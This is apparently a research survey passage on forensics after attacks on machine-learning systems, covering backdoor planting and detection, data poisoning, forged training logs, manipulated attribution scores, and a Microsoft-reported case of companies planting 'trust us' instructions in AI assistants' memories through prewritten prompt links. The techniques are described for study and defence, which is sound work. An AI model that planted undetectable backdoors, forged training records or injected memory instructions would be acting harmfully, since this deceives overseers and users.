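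Many companies keep a single model on their own servers for all customers to query. An adversarial example made against that model cannot be traced to one customer from the example alone, because everyone uses the same model. The company could instead run a differently marked version for each account. This need not be expensive, since Fang and colleagues' tracers differ only in the order of their outputs. Without marked versions, the evidence has to come from query logs. *SEA* (2023) recognised a previously seen attack from its sequence of queries with more than 90% accuracy, and the logs can show which account sent them.

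### Marks planted in training data

The owner of a dataset can also mark it, to prove later that someone trained a model on it. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) does this with data poisoning. The owner chooses a secret prompt and a random secret response, then writes texts whose gradients resemble the gradient of that prompt and response. A model trained on these texts tends to learn to answer the prompt with the response, although neither appears in the data.

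To test a suspect model, the owner enters the secret prompt and counts how many tokens of the response are among the model's 20 most likely predictions. With a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, a model that never saw the data would include any given token with a probability of 20/49,136, or about 0.04%, and all five tokens of a response about once in $10^{17}$ tries. With four secrets, the probability that the match was a coincidence was below $10^{-55}$, even though marked text made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens. The tested models had 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for much larger ones. The owner also needs to know the suspect model's design and how it splits text into tokens, and to see its most likely predictions.

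Unlike the rules for ranking marked copies, this test has a calculable rate of false alarms. But a match shows only that the model learned from the marked texts, not that they caused a particular harmful output. It also doesn't show how the developer got them, since someone else may have copied them to another website first.

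## Theory: what the traces of an attack cannot determine

Better tools could prevent many of the mistakes described so far, but not all of them, because different causes sometimes leave the same traces. Researchers have found limits of this kind for attackers, backdoors and training records. Each limit rests on assumptions, and several apply to someone who inspects a model before anything has gone wrong. An investigator who can examine an actual attack has more evidence, which can weaken those limits.

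### Different attackers, the same attack

*SHERLOC* (Choi, Ma and Alfeld, 2026) describes an attacker by three components: knowledge, capability and objective. Knowledge is the model the attacker believes they are attacking, capability is the set of changes they can make to the input, and objective is the change in output they want. The attacker picks the change that would best serve the objective if their belief about the model were correct. Given a set of observed attacks, the SHERLOC tool searches for the components whose best attacks come closest to them.

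Suppose a bank scores loan applications with a linear model, which multiplies each entry on the form by a weight and adds up the results. An applicant exaggerates their income by $a_1$ and their savings by $a_2$ to get the highest possible score. If they believe that the weights are $w$, they solve

$$\max_a\; w\cdot a\quad\text{subject to}\quad a^{\top}Ca\le b$$

The matrix $C$ describes how risky each exaggeration is, and $b$ is the most risk the applicant will accept. The best attack is

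$$a=\sqrt{\frac{b}{w^{\top}C^{-1}w}}\;C^{-1}w$$

Ann believes that the bank looks only at income, so her $w$ is (1, 0). For her, $C$ is the identity matrix and $b$ is 1, and the formula gives $a=(1,0)$. Ben believes that savings count half as much as income, so his $w$ is (2, 1). His limit is $b=2$, with

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad C^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

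For Ben, $C^{-1}w$ is (1, 0) and $w^{\top}C^{-1}w$ is 2, so his best attack is also $a=(1,0)$. He doesn't exaggerate his savings because exaggerating both entries at once carries extra risk. Ann doesn't exaggerate hers because she thinks savings don't matter. They hand in the same form, so the bank cannot tell from it which of them filled it in. If the bank's real weights are (2, 1), Ben knows the model exactly, perhaps from someone inside the bank, and Ann has guessed wrongly. Many other applicants could have handed in this form too, because replacing the lower-right 1 in Ben's $C$ with any number above 0.5 gives the same attack.

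Choi and colleagues prove a general version for linear models. If the investigator fixes any two components, some choice of the third explains the observed attack. Parts of the proof require a matrix of model weights to be invertible, and there are exceptions when it is not. For example, if an applicant thinks that only savings count, no $C$ would lead them to exaggerate only their income.

A difference in attackers' objectives can also offset a difference in their knowledge. Suppose the model has two outputs, and each attacker wants to maximise a weighted sum of their squared changes. One attacker thinks the first output reacts twice as strongly as the second and weights both equally. Another thinks they react equally but gives the first four times the weight. Both maximise $4a_1^2+a_2^2$, so with the same capability they make the same attacks.

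Collecting more forms from the same applicant would not help. An exaggeration $a$ raises the score by $w\cdot(x+a)-w\cdot x=w\cdot a$, which doesn't depend on the honest entries $x$, so the best exaggeration is the same on every form.

### What SHERLOC recovered

Each recovered component has a score, where 1 means as good as knowing the truth and 0 means no better than the starting guess. The table gives results on synthetic data for linear models and degree-two polynomial models, which also use squares and products of the inputs. It shows the best version of the tool among those that reproduced the attacks almost perfectly, with a score of at least 0.95.

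| Number of inputs | Linear: capability | Linear: objective | Linear: knowledge | Polynomial: capability | Polynomial: objective | Polynomial: knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.02–0.34 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | not reported |
| 8 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.02 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| 12 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.46–0.50 |
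| 16 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.64–0.72 |

For linear models, recovery of capability fell from 1.00 to 0.07, even though the tool received the eigenvalues of $C$, which give the shape and size of the attacker's limits, and only had to find their orientation.

Polynomial models reveal more because their slopes change from one input to the next. Let $g$ be the slopes that the attacker sees at one input. For small changes, the formula for the best attack holds with $g$ in place of $w$, and rearranging it gives

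$$b\,C^{-1}g=(a\cdot g)\,a$$

An investigator who knows $g$ and observes $a$ can compute the right-hand side, which shows what $bC^{-1}$ does to one direction. With enough attacks at inputs where $g$ points in different directions, the investigator can work out the whole matrix. A linear model has the same $g$ everywhere, so attacks after the first reveal nothing more about the matrix.

The attacker's knowledge stayed hard to recover. With 12 inputs, increasing the number of observed attacks from 100 to 5,000 raised its score only from 0.46–0.48 to 0.49–0.50. This may be partly because multiplying $w$ by ten leaves the best attack unchanged, so an investigator cannot infer from the attack how strongly the attacker expected the model to react.

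The good polynomial results also weakened on real data. On handwritten digits, the score was 0.87–0.95 for the objective but only 0.19–0.49 for capability. On a breast cancer dataset with 30 inputs, the score for capability was −4.4, which means the estimate was much further from the truth than the starting guess.

SHERLOC also assumes that the investigator knows the mathematical form of the attacker's problem and lacks only its numerical values. Choi and colleagues studied evasion attacks on simple models, so neither the proof nor the scores apply directly to deep networks. The recovery guarantee of Thaker and colleagues is compatible with the proof because it covers identifying an attack's type from a fixed list, not inferring the attacker's knowledge or aims.

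### Why a wrong answer helps a defender but not a prosecutor

Choi and colleagues then used the inferred attackers to train more robust models. They compared these models with models trained against the starting guess and against the true attacker, and calculated how much of the possible improvement training against the inferred attacker achieved.

| Component inferred | Model and data | Share of the possible improvement |
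|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | linear, energy use | 99–100% |
| Knowledge | linear, handwritten digits | 95–97% |
| Knowledge | linear, breast cancer | 89–99% |
| Knowledge | polynomial, handwritten digits | 100% |
| Objective | polynomial, handwritten digits | 72–105% |

For the linear model of handwritten digits, the tool recovered almost none of the attacker's knowledge, yet the defence was nearly as good as one built with full information. The defence needed the observed attacks. In the test on the objective, a version given the same background information but no attacks achieved only 15–20% of the possible improvement. The possible improvement was small, however: on the digits, knowing the true attacker raised the probability of a correct answer by at most 0.065. In the test on capability, the increase was usually below 0.02, which was too small to measure a benefit.

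A defender only needs to predict what the attacker will do. The bank can stop both Ann and Ben by checking every applicant's income, without knowing which of them it faces. But a prosecutor who wants to show that someone leaked the bank's weights needs evidence that is more likely if there was a leak than if there wasn't. Ann and Ben would certainly produce the same form, so the form doesn't change the odds of a leak. Only other evidence, such as access logs or messages, can change them.

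The defender's advantage lasts only while the attackers' options stay the same. Once the bank checks incomes, Ann has no reason to exaggerate anything, but Ben will start to exaggerate his savings. A bank that had concluded it was dealing with Ann would not expect the exaggerated savings.

### Backdoors that look like ordinary features

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that one cannot distinguish a backdoor's trigger from an ordinary feature of the data without assumptions about the data or the attack. They pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet photographs of cats, producing fairly realistic images, and kept the correct labels. A model trained on these images leaned towards "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else.

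Some triggers work on models that nobody has attacked. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph of something else can make an ordinary ImageNet model label it "tennis ball", and earlier work found that deer antlers have a similar effect in CIFAR-10. These examples support the argument well but are not a formal proof of impossibility.

Every method for finding backdoors therefore relies on some assumption, which an attacker can try to violate. Some methods assume that poisoned samples differ from clean ones in the network's internal features, but an attacker can design samples that blend in. Others assume that the trigger is small, so they can miss a larger one, such as a hat. A third group assumes that poisoned samples don't help the model with clean data, but carefully made clean-label poison can break that assumption.

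Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption that is harder to violate, namely that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the model's average output on examples with feature $\phi$ when $k$ training examples contain that feature. A higher output means more confidence in the example's label. The feature's strength is the effect of adding one more example:

$$s_\phi(k)=g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k)$$

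A successful backdoor must be strong at some value of $k$, because the trigger has no effect on the model's output when $k$ is zero and controls that output once $k$ is large enough. An ordinary feature stronger than the backdoor would itself make a better trigger.

To measure a feature's strength, they trained 100,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10 for each attack and fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's output from which images were in its half. They prove that if this formula is accurate enough and the trigger is the strongest feature by a sufficient margin, the poisoned images are the unique solution to a search problem. Solving that problem exactly would take too long, so they used an approximate search.

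The assumption held in seven of eight tests. It failed in a test with 5% poison, where a random half of the data contained about 1,250 poisoned images on average and adding more made no difference to the model. The same saturation makes removal tests fail when two vendors supply the same poison. Using random subsets of 30% instead of 50% solved the problem.

Removing the images with the highest scores worked well as a repair. Accuracy on images with the trigger rose from 11–76% to 83–85%, while accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. But the list of removed images would be poor evidence of which images were poisoned. In the tests with 1.5% poison, the researchers removed 5,000 images, and at most 750 of them could be poisoned, so at least 85% were not.

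An attack event makes the search easier, because the investigator can start from the sticker and look for the training photographs that led the model to link it to speed limits. It doesn't reveal intent, though, since an accidental link can cause the same error as a planted one. To tell which it was, the investigator needs the photographs' history or signs that they were edited.

### Backdoors hidden by cryptography

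Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, show that the company training a model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find. In their example, a bank pays a contractor to train its loan classifier. The contractor keeps a secret key, uses it to find slight changes to loan applications that guarantee approval, and sells those changes to customers.

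One of their constructions works with any classifier and uses a digital signature scheme, in which the holder of a secret key can sign messages and anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures but not forge them. The contractor adds a signature checker to the classifier. The checker treats one part of each application as a message and another part, such as the last digits of several amounts, as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the classifier's answer. Finding an application on which the original and altered classifiers disagree would require forging a signature, so the bank cannot find one by sending in test applications. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. It doesn't show that the checker is hidden from someone who examines the classifier's parameters.

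The other construction survives such an examination, but only for particular kinds of network. In the main one, the classifier computes

$$h(x)=\text{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+\beta_i)\big)\Big)$$

where the $g_i$ are random vectors and training sets only the $w_i$. The contractor uses the prescribed training program and clean data but draws the $g_i$ from a slightly different distribution, chosen to work with a secret vector $k$. Adding $k$ to any input shifts each cosine by about half a turn. This reverses the sign of every term, and therefore the answer. Telling the altered $g_i$ from honest ones would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard.

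*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends this approach to deep networks whose first layer compresses the input with random weights. The backdoor lets the attacker take a given input and find a different one that the network does not distinguish from it.

Tools that search the training data for a cause will fail here, because the data are clean. Tools that retrain the finished model or compare its gradients may also fail. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can rebuild a network so that it gives the same answers but has a gradient of zero for every loss. An unlearning test based on gradient descent would leave such a network unchanged, and a tool that compares gradients would get only zeros. But zero gradients everywhere would be suspicious, because ordinary training doesn't produce them.

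An attack can give investigators much stronger evidence of a backdoor. With the cosine network, an investigator who has both the altered application $x'$ and the original $x$ can compute the key as $x'-x$. If adding the key to other applications flipped their decisions, that would be strong evidence of a planted backdoor. But anyone else who had seen both versions could also have computed the key, so later attacks might not come from the contractor's customers.

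An investigator learns much less from an event that used the signature backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that examples of altered applications do not help anyone create new ones. An investigator who finds the signature checker in the classifier can still confirm that the application contains a valid signature. This would practically never happen by chance, so it shows that someone with the secret key signed the application. The investigator still can't tell who submitted it, since customers buy signed applications and anybody can resubmit an old one.

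### Why poisoned labels cannot hide a backdoor this way

Both constructions require control over the training process or the finished model. A vendor who can only supply mislabelled photographs has less power, as Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves. Suppose the attacker labels $m$ training examples according to a secret rule, and training on this sample $S$ produces a model that follows the rule on new inputs. Then

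$$h_S(x)=B\big(\text{Train}(S),x\big)$$

is a program that has learned the rule from $m$ examples, where $B$ reports whether the backdoor fires on $x$. An investigator with $m$ labelled examples of the same kind can run the same program and obtain the rule with the same error rates. If no efficient program can learn the rule, training cannot plant it either.

Kaneko tested both cases on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. An easy rule set off the backdoor if the number in one secret position was at least 512. A hard rule multiplied each of the 16 numbers by a secret weight, added the results, divided the sum by 1,024 and compared the remainder with 512. The table shows the results for 10,000 trigger examples, where 50% is chance.

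| Rule | Backdoored model follows the rule on new lists | Investigator's model recognises triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Hard | 50–51% | 48–51% |

The attacker's models classified 82% to 87% of their own training lists correctly under the hard rule, so they had memorised examples without learning the rule.

The proof assumes that the investigator knows the training procedure and has the model's parameters and as many labelled examples as the attacker used. It covers backdoors planted with wrong labels, such as the stickered stop signs, but not training inputs that the attacker optimised against the secret rule. A cryptographic backdoor is therefore reason to suspect whoever trained or handled the model, but it does not fully clear the data suppliers.

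One attack event supplies only one labelled trigger, which is seldom enough to reconstruct the rule. The investigator can create more examples by running the model on likely triggers and recording when the backdoor fires. Kaneko tried this on backdoors that required several secret strings to appear together. The investigator needed no more examples than with perfect labels for one or two strings, and about three times as many for three to eight. With ten strings, most attempts reached the limit of 10,000 examples without reconstructing the rule. A reconstructed rule can help the operator block new triggers, but it doesn't identify the poisoned files or who supplied them.

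### Training records that fit more than one dataset

A developer who keeps a complete training log can let an outsider check it. The log lists the model's parameters before and after each step, and the small group of samples (the minibatch) used in that step. The outsider recomputes each step and accepts it if the result is close enough to the recorded parameters. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows that a dishonest developer may be able to change the samples in the log and still pass this check.

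A training log can be falsified because each training step uses only the minibatch's average gradient. Suppose a minibatch contains two photographs with gradients (1, 3) and (3, 1), which average to (2, 2). Two other photographs with gradients (4, 0) and (0, 4) have the same average and would change the model in the same way. The developer can claim to have used those instead, without altering any recorded parameters. If this works at every step that involved a particular photograph, the developer can produce a log in which the model was never trained on it.

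Thudi and colleagues assume that the developer holds the whole log, that training averages over minibatches and that the outsider tolerates a small error at each step. They prove that suitable replacements exist for any tolerance above zero if the datasets come from the same source and the minibatches are large enough. Their practical attack draws many random minibatches from the permitted data and keeps the one whose update is closest to the recorded step. The result undermined the idea that a model's parameters can prove which data it learned from.

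*Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), by Baluta and colleagues, disputes how far this goes. It gives conditions, quick to check on a real training step, under which no other samples from the available data can produce exactly the same update. The conditions held at every step tested, including steps that earlier work would have called forgeable. The disagreement is over how much error to tolerate. Baluta and colleagues accept none, and found that small errors grow during training into clearly different final models. In a talk on this work, Baluta presented the check as a way for courts to settle disputes over training data "beyond reasonable doubt".

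Such a strict standard needs the original hardware and software. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, recomputed honest training steps for a small digit-reading network. On the same graphics card, the parameters differed by about $10^{-8}$ because the order of additions varied, which changed the rounding. With a setting that fixes this order, the error was zero on the same card but about $10^{-6}$ on a different model. An outsider who accepted only errors up to $10^{-8}$ would reject an honest log from another machine.

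Existing forgeries usually leave much larger errors than honest ones. When Suliman and colleagues replaced whole minibatches, the errors were at least 10,000 times the largest honest ones at standard precision, and about 100 times in the least precise number format they tested. Replacing one sample in 100 was much easier, and in the least precise format some forgeries had errors close to honest ones.

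The road-sign poison makes up 1% of the data, so a minibatch of 100 contains one poisoned photograph on average. A developer trying to hide the poison would still need a good replacement every time training used a poisoned photograph. Finding one is hardest when the model has a high loss on the photograph, as it does early in training, because few other samples then have a similar gradient.

Inventing samples could in principle work better than searching through existing ones. Suliman and colleagues prove that for fully connected networks (the simplest kind), no two different samples with ordinary labels give the same gradient when each is used alone. For larger minibatches, they prove that exact replacements can exist if pixels may take any value. They know of no efficient way to find replacements that are also valid images, and suspect there is none. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) studies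 how large the set of possible replacements is. *zkUnlearner* (2025) is one of several systems that use cryptographic proofs to resist forged records.

An attack event gives the investigator another way to test a suspicious log. Forging changes the listed samples but not the model, so the backdoor remains. The investigator can train several new models on the listed data from the recorded starting point, without returning to the recorded parameters after each step, and then show these models the stickered stop sign. If none of them misreads it, the listed data probably did not create the backdoor, and the log is suspect. If they misread it, the listed data can create the backdoor, but that doesn't prove the developer used that data. Suliman and colleagues did not try this test on backdoored models, and repeating the training of a large model would take a lot of computation.

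## Tests of wrongful blame: false flags, manipulated scores and rare poison

A forensic tool can blame an innocent supplier by chance, or because somebody has arranged the evidence. Published accuracy figures mostly cover the first case. Poison Forensics, for instance, made no mistakes on 2,500 adversarial examples and ordinary errors, but that doesn't rule out a small error rate. If the cases were independent, a tool that wrongly blamed the data 0.12% of the time would still make no mistakes in about one of every twenty such tests. Nobody had designed these inputs to incriminate a supplier, so the test doesn't show how the tool would perform on inputs that were designed to do so.

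### Staged events and invented reports

Suppose vendor A wants the developer of the road-sign classifier to blame a competitor, vendor B. A could prepare a photograph that the classifier actually misreads and that leads the forensic tool to B's data. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that Poison Forensics can be vulnerable to such a false flag. They expect it to be harder than an ordinary evasion attack, because the same input has to fool both the classifier and the tool, and the attacker needs access to the training data. They left methods for doing this to future work and did not measure a success rate. The access requirement protects a developer who keeps all the training data private, but it offers less protection when much of the data comes from public websites or when the attacker is a vendor who supplied part of it.

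Somebody could also report an error that never happened. CodeTracer, the tool for tracing insecure code suggestions, looks especially vulnerable because it compares training files with the reported suggestion and never runs the coding assistant. If an invented suggestion resembled insecure code that a programmer had once published by mistake, the search would probably return that programmer's file. Gao and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that users report honestly, and cite nine earlier works for the same assumption. They name invented reports as a limitation and recommend a light human review. The code in an invented report would still be insecure, so the reviewer would have to run the assistant on the same prompt to check whether it made the suggestion. Even that may be inconclusive, since a language model can answer the same prompt in different ways.

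UTrace relies on honest reports too. The safeguard that Rose and colleagues suggest adding is a cryptographic commitment.

### What a commitment would prove

A commitment fixes a piece of information without revealing it. When the classifier answers a query, the operator could compute

$$c=H(x,y,v,r)$$

where $x$ is the input, $y$ is the output, $v$ is the version of the model and $r$ is a random number. $H$ is a hash function, which turns any data into a short code in such a way that nobody can feasibly find different data with the same code. The operator signs $c$ and gives it to the user together with $r$. To report an error later, the user reveals all four values, and the investigator recomputes the code. A user who had changed the input or invented the output would get a different code. The random number prevents outsiders who see $c$ from testing guesses about a private input.

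An investigator may not need commitments for an ordinary image classifier, because running the photograph through a saved copy of the model shows whether the error is real. Commitments are more useful when answers vary from run to run, or when the operator has since replaced the model. They also suit the private training that UTrace is meant for, in which no single server can read the queries.

A commitment doesn't protect against a staged event, because both the photograph and the wrong answer are genuine. It also doesn't show that a car's camera took the photograph. It proves only what the operator signed, so an operator working with the accuser could sign a false output. To rule that out, the operator would also have to commit to the model's parameters and prove that they produce the reported output.

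### Contributors who change their own scores

An honest report can still lead investigators to blame the wrong person if somebody has manipulated the influence scores. Most experiments on such manipulation come from research on paying for data, where a supplier earns more if its samples have high scores, whereas in an investigation high scores make a supplier look guilty.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, studied a developer who pays for the most influential training samples for each test input. A supplier with the samples $A$ receives the share

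$$s(A)=\frac{1}{k\,|V|}\sum_{v\in V}\big|A\cap \text{Top}_k(v)\big|$$

where $V$ is the set of test inputs and $\text{Top}_k(v)$ contains the $k=100$ training samples with the highest scores for the input $v$. In most tests, the cheating supplier provided about 1% of the data. It could make only small changes to real samples and left the labels alone. It had no access to the other suppliers' data, the model's parameters or the scores, but it could learn from an earlier version of the system, because the developer retrained on mostly the same data. In one attack, the supplier knew what kind of data the developer used and how the training worked. In the other, it could only send queries to the earlier model. The table shows how many times larger its share became.

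| Training data and model | Scoring method | Supplier knows the kind of data | Supplier can only send queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, logistic regression | influence functions | 4.6 | 6.4 |
| Smaller set of digits, small network | Data Shapley | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| MNIST digits, convolutional network | TRAK | 4.2 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | TRAK | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Shakespeare's text, small language model | TRAK | not tested | 2.6 |

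The CIFAR-10 result is weaker than it looks because random changes of the same size also raised the supplier's share, from 0.95% to 1.25%. The query attack raised it to 1.76%, only 1.4 times the share reached with random changes.

A supplier can use these attacks to inflate its own score but can do little to change anyone else's. Wang, Deng and colleagues prove, for influence functions under some smoothness conditions, that changing one of $n$ training samples shifts the other samples' scores by an amount that shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. To frame vendor B this way, an attacker would have to alter B's own files, for example after breaking into its server. B might not notice, because the changes are slight and the labels stay correct.

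The query attack makes the model less confident about a sample's correct label, which raises the sample's loss and lengthens its gradient. Influence functions give higher scores to samples with longer gradients. Cosine scores, as in UTrace, don't depend on gradient length and may be harder to inflate, although the fast version's first selection uses inner products and would remain vulnerable. The experiments did not include cosine scores, so this is only a prediction.

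Memorisation scores, which measure how much training on a sample affects a model's answer on it, can also be manipulated. Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi (2025), in *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores*, manipulated them in a range of image classification tasks, using only the model's outputs and modest computation.

Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, moved the attack to federated learning. The server credits a participant for how much its update $g$ improves the current model $w_t$:

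$$\Delta_t(g)=U(w_t+g)-U(w_t)$$

$U$ is a measure of performance such as accuracy. Credit accumulates over all rounds, so a small but persistent advantage can change the final ranking. One participant mixed a few synthetic samples into its training and consistently raised its own score. In an example with several participants, most honest participants' shares fell, while a few stayed the same or rose slightly. The model's accuracy hardly changed, and defences that check for unusual updates did not detect the manipulation.

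The access this attack needs is less clear. Under the threat model, the attacker has only its own data and the shared model, but the algorithm as described also uses the median of the honest participants' updates as a reference. Gao, Hui and colleagues warn that manipulated scores could lead a system to misidentify harmful participants. However, their scores measure how useful a participant is overall, while a forensic score measures responsibility for one wrong answer. The experiments show that one participant can disturb the scores of others, but not that it can choose which participant is blamed.

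### Developers who choose the culprit

The party that trains the model can come much closer to choosing which training sample gets blamed. In *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024) picked a training sample at random and adjusted the model until influence functions ranked that sample first. They did not change the training data, the test data or the scoring program. They repeated this for 50 samples, using linear classifiers built on the features of a pretrained image network.

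| Dataset | Success with an accuracy loss of at most 3 points | Best success | Accuracy loss at best success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64% | 90% | 5.7 points |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 88% | 94% | 5.4 points |
| Caltech-101 | 74% | 85% | 3.8 points |

Giving the chosen sample more weight in training was never enough to rank it first. Yadav and colleagues also prove that some samples have scores that no choice of model can manipulate.

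This matters for forensics because the developer often runs the investigation. Shan and colleagues expect the model's owner or a trusted third party to operate their tool, and CodeTracer is designed for the company that provides the coding assistant. A developer who had failed to secure its own server would have a reason to blame a vendor. The experiments are far from showing that a developer could do this. They used linear models and scores for a whole test set, whereas a developer would have to produce the ranking it wanted for one attack event on a deep network.

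A developer who invented the scores instead of manipulating the model would be easier to catch. Real influence scores come from a fixed formula, so a table of scores for many test inputs has a regular structure. Yadav and colleagues prove that an auditor who can supply test inputs can check for this structure without seeing the training data. The number of queries needed grows only in proportion to the number of input features. A manipulated model passes this check because its scores are computed correctly. To detect the manipulation, an auditor would need access to the training process or its logs, and could then retrain the model and see whether the same samples score highest.

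### How often an accusation is right

Even without manipulation, a low false positive rate can produce mostly wrong accusations. Suppose a training set contains 80,000 clean files and 20 poisoned ones, and a tool finds all 20 with a false positive rate of 0.1%. The tool also flags about 80 clean files, so four in five accusations are wrong. For 19 in 20 to be right, it could flag only one clean file, which requires a false positive rate of about 0.001%. CodeTracer's measured false positive rates in a setting of this size were between 0.03% and 0.09%.

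Accusations against contributors start from better odds, because there are fewer innocent candidates. Let $p$ be the share of contributors who are guilty, $t$ the probability that the tool flags a guilty one and $f$ the probability that it flags an innocent one. By Bayes' rule, a flagged contributor is guilty with probability

$$P(\text{guilty}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{p\,t}{p\,t+(1-p)\,f}$$

With one guilty contributor among ten, $t=0.95$ and $f=0.001$, the probability that an accused contributor is guilty is about 99%. Suppose someone also successfully frames each innocent contributor 5% of the time. Then $f$ rises to about 0.051 and the probability falls to about 67%. About one accusation in three is now wrong, although the tool is as accurate as before.

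The assumptions vary from row to row in the table. The second row uses a detection rate of 50%, the rate UTrace achieved for a single culprit in the Witches' Brew attack.

| Situation | Flagged contributor is guilty, no framing | With 5% framing |
|---|---|---|
| One guilty among 10, tool catches 95% | 99% | 67% |
| One guilty among 10, tool catches 50% | 98% | 52% |
| One guilty among 1,000, tool catches 95% | 49% | 2% |
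| 10 contributors, one event in 100 is an attack with one culprit, tool catches 95% | 49% | 2% |

In the last row, the investigator runs the tool on every reported error. Most of these errors are ordinary mistakes, each with ten innocent contributors whom the tool could flag. If the investigator first establishes that an attack took place, the first row applies instead.

Using several events also helps against chance errors. Rose and colleagues suggest that the most difficult attacks may require more than one event. In the first row with framing, two flags raise the probability of guilt from 67% to about 97% if they are independent. But someone who has framed a contributor once can probably do it again. If a successful framing always works twice, the probability stays at about 67% after the second flag. The second event counts as separate evidence only if the investigator obtains it from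 a different source, such as the operator's own logs.

Nobody knows whether 5% is realistic, because the tests of these tools did not include attempts to frame an innocent party. The true rate could be close to zero for a tool whose reported events are checked and whose training data is private, and much higher for one that accepts any report.

### When poison is rarer than in the tests

Shan and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training data in their simple backdoor tests, and Rose and colleagues poisoned 5% in theirs. Stealthier attacks use less than 1%, and in Anthropic's largest language model experiments, about one poisoned document in a million was enough for the attack to work.

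For three Poison Forensics results, the next table shows what precision would be at lower shares of poison if recall and the false positive rate stayed the same.

| Attack | Measured at 10% | Calculated at 1% | Calculated at 0.1% | Calculated at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 95% | 64% | 15% |
| BadNets, ImageNet | 99.1% | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| Trojan, face images | 99.8% | 98% | 82% | 31% |

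The assumption may be too pessimistic. On Bullseye Polytope, which poisons only 0.01% of the data, the tool's precision stayed above 98%. On CIFAR-10, this means roughly one wrongly flagged image in every 13 investigations. The tool may wrongly flag fewer clean samples when there are fewer poisoned ones. Rose and colleagues also argue that when poison is rare, each poisoned sample has to contribute more to the attack and should therefore stand out more clearly.

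The Bullseye Polytope result therefore still holds when poison is rare, and the results for Witches' Brew and the malware backdoor hold at the 1% poison rate used in those tests. But Bullseye Polytope works well only when the victim builds on a pretrained network that the attacker knows, so its result is weak evidence about a rare backdoor in a model trained from scratch. Poison Forensics was also less precise in the code tests by Gao and colleagues, where most of the files it flagged were clean.

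CodeTracer's recall holds up when the number of clean files rises to 8 million, but its precision was already low with 80,000. UTrace has a high detection rate for BadNets but a lower one for Witches' Brew, which uses little poison. The small amount of poison may not be the only reason, since Witches' Brew also keeps its labels correct and often fails.

Guilty contributors are also common in these tests. In the main experiments, between one and four of the ten contributors were guilty. Rose and colleagues tried 20 contributors and found slightly worse results for BadNets and better ones for the attack that mislabels a group of similar images, but up to eight of the 20 were guilty in that second test. Most tests of FLForensics, the tool for federated learning, had 20 malicious participants among 100. If only one of the 100 were malicious, the tool would falsely accuse about four honest participants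 at its worst measured false positive rate of 3.8%, and correctly accuse at most one.

The requirements are strictest for pretraining data. In a set of 260 million documents with 250 poisoned ones, a tool that found all 250 could flag at most 13 clean documents and still be right in 95% of its accusations. That is a false positive rate of one in 20 million, and measuring it would take hundreds of millions of clean documents.

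## Real incidents: how attacks on deployed systems have been traced

In the public cases below, the evidence came from web addresses, account records, code histories and the sources cited in an answer. Eleven search queries found no case solved with a poison traceback or attack classification tool. Such a case may exist, because only one query covered poisoning incidents in general and none covered MITRE ATLAS (a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems) or malicious models on the sharing platform Hugging Face.

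### Instructions planted in assistants' memories

Many AI assistants store facts about the user in a memory that they consult in later conversations. Microsoft (2026) found companies using "Summarize with AI" buttons to plant instructions in that memory. Each button links to an assistant, and the link's web address can contain a prewritten prompt. When someone clicks, the assistant receives the prompt as if the user had typed it. A typical prompt asks for a summary of the page and then tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.

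Microsoft's researchers noticed the pattern while reviewing AI-related web addresses in email traffic. Over 60 days, they found 50 different prompts from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products.

This was easy to trace because the address contains the instruction, the assistant it is meant for and the company that would benefit. Investigators could read these directly, whereas classifiers of altered images have to infer the attack program from faint patterns in the pixels. The researchers also traced the trend to free tools such as CiteMET, a package of ready-made code for adding these buttons to a website. Microsoft doesn't say how many of the 31 companies used CiteMET.

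The figures also count only attempts, and it is unclear how often the instructions worked. Their effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported. The report gives no count of altered memories or of users who received biased advice, and its example of a finance chief who signs a large contract because of a planted recommendation is hypothetical.

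A link doesn't prove who wrote it, either. Somebody could email links containing instructions for assistants to trust a competitor, hoping the competitor gets blamed. A button on the promoted company's own website is stronger evidence, although a marketing agency may have installed it without explaining what it does.

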